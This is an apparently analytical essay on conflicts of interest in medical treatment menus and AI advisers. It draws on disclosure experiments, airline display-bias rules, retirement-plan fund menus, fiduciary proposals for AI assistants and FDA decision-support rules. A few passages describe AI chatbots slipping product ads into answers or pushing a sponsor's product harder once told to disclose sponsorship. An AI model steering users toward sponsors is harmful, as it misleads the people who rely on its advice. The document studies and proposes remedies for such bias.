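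The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure made advice less biased where advisers were expected to put the client first, as in medicine, and could make it more biased where they were not. A hospital pharmacist may therefore respond to a disclosure rule differently from a vendor's sales team.

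The way people receive a disclosure also affects how free they feel to refuse the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A patient might feel the same pressure if a doctor announced a conflict during the visit, which is a reason for the hospital to send the information in advance.

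Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) tested disclosure in a field experiment with about 1,900 Cleveland Clinic patients, reported in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*. Some patients received a letter before their appointment about their doctor's payments from industry. They learned something about the payments from the letter, but it did not detectably change their trust in the doctor or whether they kept the appointment. Their response may be reasonable, since most patients had not arranged to see another doctor and could not tell whether the payments mattered.

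Experts do not reliably make better use of disclosure. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly chose which reviewers at a medical journal saw authors' conflict-of-interest statements, and the reviewers' ratings were almost the same either way. Disclosure can also lead experts to discount good evidence. When Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials, the doctors were much less willing to prescribe a drug if industry had funded its trial, even when the trial was rigorous.

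### Disclosure by an AI adviser

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that a chatbot should have to disclose conflicts of interest as a lawyer or doctor would, perhaps in a line at the top of a message. For example, a platform funded by payday lenders would disclose that funding to a user who asked about business loans. Erickson adds that the chatbot might decline to answer if a conflict could do enough harm. The paper does not test this proposal, and users told of a conflict would still have to work out how far to discount the advice, which is the problem the coin-jar experiment exposed.

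The few tests of disclosure with AI are not encouraging. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot that worked product ads into its answers. Many did not notice the ads, and participants preferred answers with hidden ads to answers without any. The chatbot offered a disclosure that people could click on, but they tended to ask about advertising in the chat instead. An operator should therefore make sure the chatbot answers such questions truthfully.

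Telling people they are reading AI output, as the EU now requires, may not make them more sceptical either. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues (2025) with about 1,600 Americans, labelling policy arguments as AI-written did not make them less persuasive, although most people believed the label. Those arguments had no sponsor, so the experiment shows only that an AI label has little effect.

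Disclosure can ease the conscience of the people who write a language model's instructions, though the model itself has no conscience to ease. An instruction to disclose a sponsorship might also make the model push the sponsor harder, because its training data includes many examples of human salesmanship. An auditor could easily check this by running the same sponsored-flight cases with and without the instruction and counting how often the model recommends the expensive flight.

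### Readers other than the person advised

Defenders of disclosure reply that these experiments test the wrong readers. A patient cannot investigate a vendor, but a purchaser, journalist or prosecutor can, and each can act for thousands of patients.

Some of the evidence in earlier sections suggests that disclosure can help even if patients never read it. Researchers found guideline authors' undeclared ties by searching public databases, and the US cancer network seems to have enforced its payment limits better after researchers publicised breaches.

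In a more recent case, Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The vendors' pay depends partly on the money saved by denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records and published a second set in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that clinicians' reviews raised the figure to 84%, which means clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Medicare had also sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors without announcing it. A patient whose operation was delayed could not have discovered any of this alone.

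A written disclosure is also useful because it can later be shown to be false. Practice Fusion's account manager kept the sales forecast out of the written proposal, which was easy because nobody had to sign a statement about the alert's purpose. If the company had been required to state in writing that no marketing staff had edited the list, it would have had to refuse the edits, admit to them or lie. A lie would have been simpler for prosecutors to prove than an illegal payment.

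The defenders are right about this, but their argument depends on somebody reading the disclosures. The labels under HTI-1 were visible only to a vendor's own customers, and were later removed partly because no one could show that those customers had looked at them. A public register of sponsors and edits would be open to researchers and rival vendors, who have stronger reasons to search it than a busy hospital does. The register might embarrass some honest companies, since many funders have legitimate reasons to take part, but hiding the relationship from everyone would be much worse.

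### A model disclosure

The table below compares a disclosure for the knee arthritis menu in the invented audit with a vague version that a lawyer might prefer. The disclosure includes some further invented details.

| | Specific version | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Company A, which makes Gel A, paid us $240,000 in 2026 from its marketing budget. | We may receive support from industry partners. |
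| Authors and edits | Our pharmacist wrote this list in March. In April, Company A asked us to pre-select repeat prescriptions of Gel A, and we did. | Our clinical team developed this content with input from experts. |
| Omissions | Generic version of Gel A: our database holds one gel per ingredient. Supervised exercise: no order code; refer by letter. Pain-relieving cream: out of stock nationally. | This list is not exhaustive. Clinicians should use their own judgement. |
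| Influence on answers | The assistant reads a document from Company A. In tests on 60 cases, Gel A came first in 42% of answers with the document and 30% without it. All of the difference came from patients with poor kidney function. | Sponsors do not determine our recommendations. |

Every sentence in the vague version could be true. That version would satisfy a rule requiring vendors to "disclose relevant commercial relationships and the limitations of the tool", and the vendor could paste it unchanged under every menu it sells. A simple test is whether each sentence would still be true if Company A had never paid or asked for anything. All five sentences in the vague version would be. To get useful disclosures, a rule has to require names, amounts, dates and the actual options omitted.

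A specific disclosure is also useful because it would embarrass the vendor. A vendor that has to publish "our database holds one gel per ingredient" may prefer to fix the database. If an omission is easy to fix, the vendor should fix it rather than just disclose it.

Few doctors will read the whole table between patients. The hospital's purchasing team should get all of it, and a regulator should be able to get the drafts and test results on request. The doctor needs only one line beside the menu: "Not listed: generic Gel A (order by ingredient name); supervised exercise (refer by letter)." The prescription could come with a sentence telling the patient that a cheaper gel has the same ingredient.

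The hospital can test whether the line works by showing it to a random half of its doctors and comparing how many orders each half places for the generic gel. In the invented audit, switching half of the patients who unnecessarily received the brand to the generic would save about $12,150 a year. Adding the generic to the list would probably save more.

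## Choosing who may set the menu, and under what rules

A note listing the treatments missing from the menu helps only the doctors who read it. The remedies below change the menu or restrict the person who controls it.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs | How a setter can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar sponsors from drafting | Edits that a sponsor asks for | The sponsor's money and some product knowledge | Take the money through a third party; favour its own products |
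| Independent approval committee | Omissions and defaults that nobody has justified | Experts' time; slower updates | Control the drafts that the committee sees |
| Neutral ordering rule | Lists that rank options by who sells them | Enforcement | Pick a neutral-looking criterion that favours the same products |
| Duty of loyalty to the user | Self-serving choices that no specific rule covers | Lawsuits and legal uncertainty | Argue that the favoured option is good for the user |
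| "None of these" or free entry | Omissions that the user notices | Typing errors; fewer automatic safety checks | Make the entry slow or hard to find |
| Random or rotating order | The advantage of being listed first | Users can no longer rely on habit | List the same product several times |

### Neutral ordering: the airline systems

In the early 1980s, travel agents searched for flights on computer reservation systems, each owned by an airline. The US Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) recounts that the systems often listed their owners' flights above rival flights that suited the customer better, and left out some attractive rival services and fares. This worked because agents were busy and tended to book one of the first flights they saw. The traveller never saw the screen, and might assume that a better flight had sold out.

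In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, adopted rules against display bias. A company running a reservation system could no longer use an airline's identity to select or rank flights, but it could choose its own criteria if it applied them consistently.

That freedom left a loophole in the rules. In the 1990s the Apollo system, which United and several other airlines owned, adopted criteria that favoured connecting flights on large airlines over one-stop flights on smaller ones. An agent searching for flights from Seattle to Burbank could see Alaska Airlines' one-stop flight listed well below connections that left up to an hour earlier and arrived later. Alaska estimated that the display would cost it $15 million a year. In response, the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) required each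 system to offer at least one display without a blanket preference for connections on a single airline.

The Apollo case suggests a useful test for medical menus. The Alaska flight was quicker than the connections listed above it, which was easy to show without knowing how Apollo ranked flights. An auditor can likewise look for a treatment listed above an alternative that is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Such clear cases will be rarer among drugs than among flights, but one example is a branded pill listed above an identical, cheaper generic. Alaska also had the money and motive to complain, whereas few companies would complain on behalf of physical therapy.

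The European Union adopted its own code of conduct for reservation systems in 1989 and replaced it in 2009 with Regulation 80/2009. The new code barred ranking criteria that related even indirectly to an airline's identity, which gives a regulator a stronger argument against a display like Apollo's. It also placed extra duties on airlines that owned or controlled a system.

The US Department of Transportation, by contrast, let most of its rules expire in January 2004 and its ban on display bias that July. By late 2003, US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and were selling more tickets on their own websites. The department still expected systems to sell better positions to airlines, but thought the internet would soon make comparison easy enough to limit the harm. The evidence for this was thin at the time. In a 2001 survey that the department cited, only 13% of travel agents with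 internet access often used it to check for lower fares. The department's later rule, *Electronic Airline Information Systems*, prohibits display bias only if it is undisclosed.

The airlines gave up direct control of their reservation systems when they sold them, but an independent owner can still sell a place on a system's list. Purdue got extended-release opioids onto a menu by paying Practice Fusion, a company it did not own.

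Bias can also move to parts of the system the rules do not cover. The US rules left travel agencies free to design their own displays, and American Airlines once offered agencies software for building displays that strongly favoured American. A drug maker could similarly offer hospitals a ready-made order set for software whose default settings are neutral. A rule on how options are ordered should therefore apply to the screen the doctor sees, whoever configured it.

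A US regulator that wrote such a rule should also expect a free-speech challenge. One campaign group argued that the airline display rules violated the First Amendment. The department replied that the rules prevented misleading displays without stopping anyone from listing or advertising a flight.

### A duty of loyalty: the retirement plans

Many American workers save for retirement in a 401(k) plan, where they choose from a menu of investment funds. The employer often hires a fund company to run the plan and help set the menu, and that company usually has its own funds to sell. US law requires those who manage a plan to act solely in the savers' interest, so these plans show how a duty of loyalty works in practice.

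Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2015), in *It Pays to Set the Menu*, collected the menus of 2,494 plans from 1998 to 2009. They ranked each fund against others of the same type by its returns over the previous three years, then checked which funds the plans dropped.

| Fund's past performance | Dropped each year, if the plan's own fund company managed it | Dropped each year, if another company managed it |
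|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | 13.7% | 25.5% |
| Best tenth | About 15% | About 15% |

Fund companies thus protected their own funds most when the funds were doing badly. Pool and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at funds that were in-house for one plan and outside funds for another, which makes it less likely that the companies' own funds differed in ways that justified keeping them. Plans that dropped an in-house fund also added a new in-house fund in the same year 95.7% of the time, while plans that dropped an outside fund added another from the same outside company only 43.2% of the time.

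The poorly performing funds of their own that the companies kept did worse than comparable investments by about 3.96% over the following year, or roughly $400 for every $10,000 invested. This suggests that the companies did not keep them because they knew something good about the funds that past returns did not show.

Savers generally did not correct for the menu's bias and left their money in poorly performing funds, so the bias affected their retirement savings. This is more worrying than the evidence on doctors, because savers had months to reconsider and could look up a fund's returns.

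Employers are supposed to supervise the fund companies, but they have a conflict of interest too. Pool and colleagues point out that an employer may pay less to run the plan if it lets the fund company favour its own funds. A hospital that accepts a free AI tool has a similar conflict. The bias appeared in larger plans as well as smaller ones, so being a large customer is not enough to prevent it.

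These results do not prove that a duty of loyalty is useless, because there was no comparison group of plans without one. The duty probably made menus broader without making them fair. Pool and colleagues say that the law and pressure from employers helped bring rival funds onto menus. Among plans run by fund companies, the share offering funds from more than one company rose from 66.4% in 1998 to 91.1% in 2009.

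A more specific rule might have helped, such as one requiring a plan to review every fund that spent three years in the worst tenth and to drop it unless someone independent gave a written reason to keep it. A medical software vendor could similarly publish one rule for adding and removing treatments and apply it to its own products as well as its rivals'.

### Fiduciary duties for AI assistants

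A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a duty to act in another person's interest. Two papers from 2026 propose extending this idea to AI assistants. Erickson places the duty on the companies that design and deploy the assistant, to answer the objection that a tool cannot owe anyone a duty. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a developer takes on such a duty by building an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites the user to rely on it over weeks or months. On this view, a developer could not escape the duty by denying it in the terms of service.

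Lange's treatment of conflicts of interest is the most useful part for anyone setting a menu. The developer must eliminate a conflict if possible, or else neutralise it so that it does not affect the developer's judgement. If neither is possible, the developer must stop the activity. In the invented audit of the knee arthritis assistant, eliminating the conflict would mean refusing the gel maker's money. Neutralising it might mean keeping staff who deal with the gel maker away from the list, recording the reason for each change and having an outsider review those records. If neither worked, the assistant would have to stop recommending gels.

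Under this approach, a developer can breach its duty without harming anyone. Lange compares the developer to a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits, and who is in breach even if the venture succeeds. A regulator would therefore not have to prove that the branded gel was worse for patients, which is often the hardest thing to show.

Both proposals fit a personal chatbot better than clinical software. Lange's argument depends on a long relationship, so it may not cover a single question about a drug. The user of clinical software is also often a doctor, though the patient has the most to lose. A law based on these ideas would have to state that the developer owes the duty to the patient as well.

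Lange also discusses objections that Khan and Pozen raised in 2019 against similar proposals for online platforms. They argued that the conflicts are built into the platforms' business, that courts would struggle to enforce the duty at such a scale, and that calling a company a fiduciary might displace stronger regulation. Lange replies by limiting the duty to assistants that people rely on over time and offering it as an addition to regulation. This answers the last objection better than the first, because a company that depends on advertising revenue cannot eliminate the conflict without changing its business.

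A deeper objection is that someone still has to decide what a user's "best interest" is, and whoever does so is in effect another menu setter. Erickson accepts that the answer varies between cultures and that reconciling those differences with universal rights is an open question. In the formula for the loss from a menu, a duty of loyalty determines whose interests u measures, but not the score each option gets. One patient with knee pain may prefer a gel to an exercise class that takes two evenings a week, even if the class works slightly better, while another may prefer the class. If the developer assigns the scores, it also decides what counts as loyal.

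The objection is right, but the duty is still useful because it is often easier to identify a disloyal reason for an omission than to agree on the best treatment. "The gel maker pays us" is disloyal under any definition of the patient's interest. Where the patient's interest is less clear, the software could ask patients what matters to them, and people with no stake in the result could set the remaining scores before they see how the products rank. Enforcement will probably be harder than it is for retirement plans, where the bias persisted even though everyone could measure results in money.

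### How device law shapes the menu

A regulator can also influence a menu by deciding which software needs its approval. The US law that exempts some decision-support software from the device rules, passed in December 2016, sets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a published guideline.
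3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets those professionals check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives its recommendations to patients fails the third condition. FDA officials explained at an event recorded in the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that a list of options meets the condition, ranked or not, but a single specific recommendation does not. The law firm Cooley (2023) attributed the preference for lists in the FDA's 2022 guidance to concern about automation bias.

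The January 2026 guidance kept this reading but made an exception for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another is software that sends a patient with chronic back pain either to a surgeon or to treatment without surgery. The FDA would still regulate similar software for back pain caused by an accident, because a doctor in an emergency may have no time to check the reasoning. The agency also said that software built on a language model can meet the fourth condition if it gives clinicians enough information to check its advice.

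The main argument for the change is that the old policy produced worse menus. Lazarus (2026), a physician, writes in *FDA loosens AI oversight* that developers had been adding options to their lists to avoid regulation, even when only one was appropriate. The law firm Frier Levitt reports the same criticism. Such padding can be dangerous, as with the penicillin in the worked example.

The main argument against the change is that it trusts developers to judge when only one option is appropriate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) notes that the agency gave examples but no definition of "clinically appropriate". Lazarus expects commercial pressure to encourage generous interpretations, and doubts that busy doctors will read an explanation when the recommendation looks reasonable. The FDA's antibiotic example illustrates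 the problem, because the agency assumes in it that only one antibiotic is suitable, although doctors can often choose among several.

The way the agency made the change has also drawn criticism. FDA Law Blog points out that the agency did not ask for public comment and can withdraw the exception whenever it likes. According to the National Law Review, the FDA had defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them.

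The critics are right about the missing definition, but going back to lists would not solve the problem. The Practice Fusion menu had nine courses of action, and a vendor can easily list a sponsor's drug among weak alternatives. The number of options is little indication of whether the right ones are included. It would be better to let software recommend one treatment, provided the developer records which alternatives it rejected and why. The FDA recommends that developers explain their algorithm, data and test results, but its summary of what to include does not mention rejected options. Buyers can ask for a record of those options without waiting for the agency.

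### Barring sponsors and appointing a committee

Some companies refuse sponsors. Heidi's *Clinical Advice Is Not for Sale* (2026) promises that the company's AI tool for clinicians will never carry paid placement, sponsored recommendations, or advertising for medicines or devices. Heidi argues that disclosing sponsorship is not enough. The promise is voluntary, so a hospital that relies on it should put it in the contract.

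A ban costs the vendor income, which customers then have to replace. The vendor may also lose some expertise, because a manufacturer often knows more than anyone else about its product's doses and side effects. The vendor can keep that expertise by accepting written comments from manufacturers and publishing them, while its own staff draft the list. The ban should cover indirect payments too, or a sponsor could fund a medical society to write the list instead.

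Barring sponsors does not prevent bias from a vendor's own products, a hospital's budget or a badly designed database. An independent committee can address all three, but only if it sees more than the vendor's draft. The earlier result on agenda setters suggests that a person who writes every version can steer a divided committee. The committee should therefore receive an independent list of feasible treatments alongside the draft, and be able to add options as well as approve or reject them. Some members should come from outside the hospital, because its own staff may share its interest in saving money.

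Committees are slow, and one that cannot meet can keep a good new treatment off the menu, as the dispute over US vaccine recommendations showed. One solution is a deadline after which the software could list a newly approved treatment as "not yet reviewed" if the committee has not considered it within, say, 60 days. Automatic listing would be unwise for a treatment with serious known risks, so the committee's chair should be able to delay it by giving a reason.

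### Free entry and random order

A free-entry box makes it easier to refuse everything on the menu. In the worked example, the average loss would fall from 0.75 points to 0.5 if the box raised the share of doctors who order the missing generic pill anyway from one in four to one in two. The box doesn't help patients whose doctors have never heard of the missing treatment.

Free entry also produces a useful record. If doctors type in the same treatment every week, it probably belongs on the menu. But software may not recognise a typed order well enough to check it for allergies or a dangerous dose, so a pharmacist may have to review it. A setter who wants to discourage free entry can hide the box or demand a long explanation. A buyer can check for this by comparing how many clicks it takes to order a treatment from the menu and from outside it.

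An AI system needs an equivalent of "none of these" among its possible actions so that it can recommend further tests or a specialist's opinion, which the AI Clinician cannot do.

Random order is useful when several options are equally good and the only question is which company gets the advantage of being first. It also lets a hospital measure that advantage by comparing how often doctors choose a product when it is first and when it is last. Changing the order every time might make doctors click the wrong line out of habit. Rotating it once a month, on a different schedule in each clinic, would reduce that risk and still allow the comparison.

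A company can defeat random order by taking up more lines. If a product has k of the n lines on a list, its chance of appearing first is

$$\frac{k}{n}$$

If prescribing software shuffled its lines at random, a brand with three pack sizes on separate lines would appear above a single generic 75% of the time. The software should therefore shuffle products instead, and show pack sizes only after the doctor has chosen a product. Airlines had a similar opportunity, because a booking system could list one flight several times under different airlines' codes. The Department of Transportation proposed limiting this but dropped the proposal in 2004.

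Random order is a mistake when one option is clearly better. Suppose 20% of doctors choose whichever treatment is listed first, and one of four treatments is worth 1 point more than each of the others. Compared with always listing the best treatment first, shuffling gives 15% of patients (three-quarters of 20%) a worse treatment and lowers the average outcome by 0.15 points.

### Matching the remedy to the situation

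The rules should treat a payer that wants to limit costs differently from a sponsor, because the payer has a legitimate reason to influence what doctors order. Surescripts, a company that connects doctors with insurers and pharmacies, offers a tool that shows what a drug will cost the patient, along with alternatives. It says its network is neutral and does not favour specific drugs. But the alternatives come from the patient's benefit plan, so the payer can bias the menu even if Surescripts is neutral. A payer's right to decide what it covers should not extend to deciding which treatments a patient hears about.

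| Situation | What to do | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Many equivalent options | Rotate the order, give each product one line and show prices | A fixed order, even an alphabetical one |
| One clearly best option | List it first or recommend it alone; record why the others are worse; allow free entry; set a date to review the evidence | Random order; padding the list |
| A sponsor with a product on the list | Bar the sponsor from funding or drafting the menu; have a committee compare it with an independent list | Relying on disclosure or a general duty of loyalty |
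| A payer limiting cost | Keep suitable treatments visible even if the payer does not cover them; show prices; put a patients' representative on the committee | Treating a neutral supplier as proof of a neutral menu |

Some menus fit more than one row. The knee arthritis menu had two equivalent gels and a sponsor that made one of them. The hospital should deal with the sponsor first, because a sponsor that can influence the list can also influence which products count as equivalent. Once someone independent has confirmed that the two gels are equivalent, rotating their order is reasonable if they cost about the same. If the generic is $30 cheaper, it should come first.
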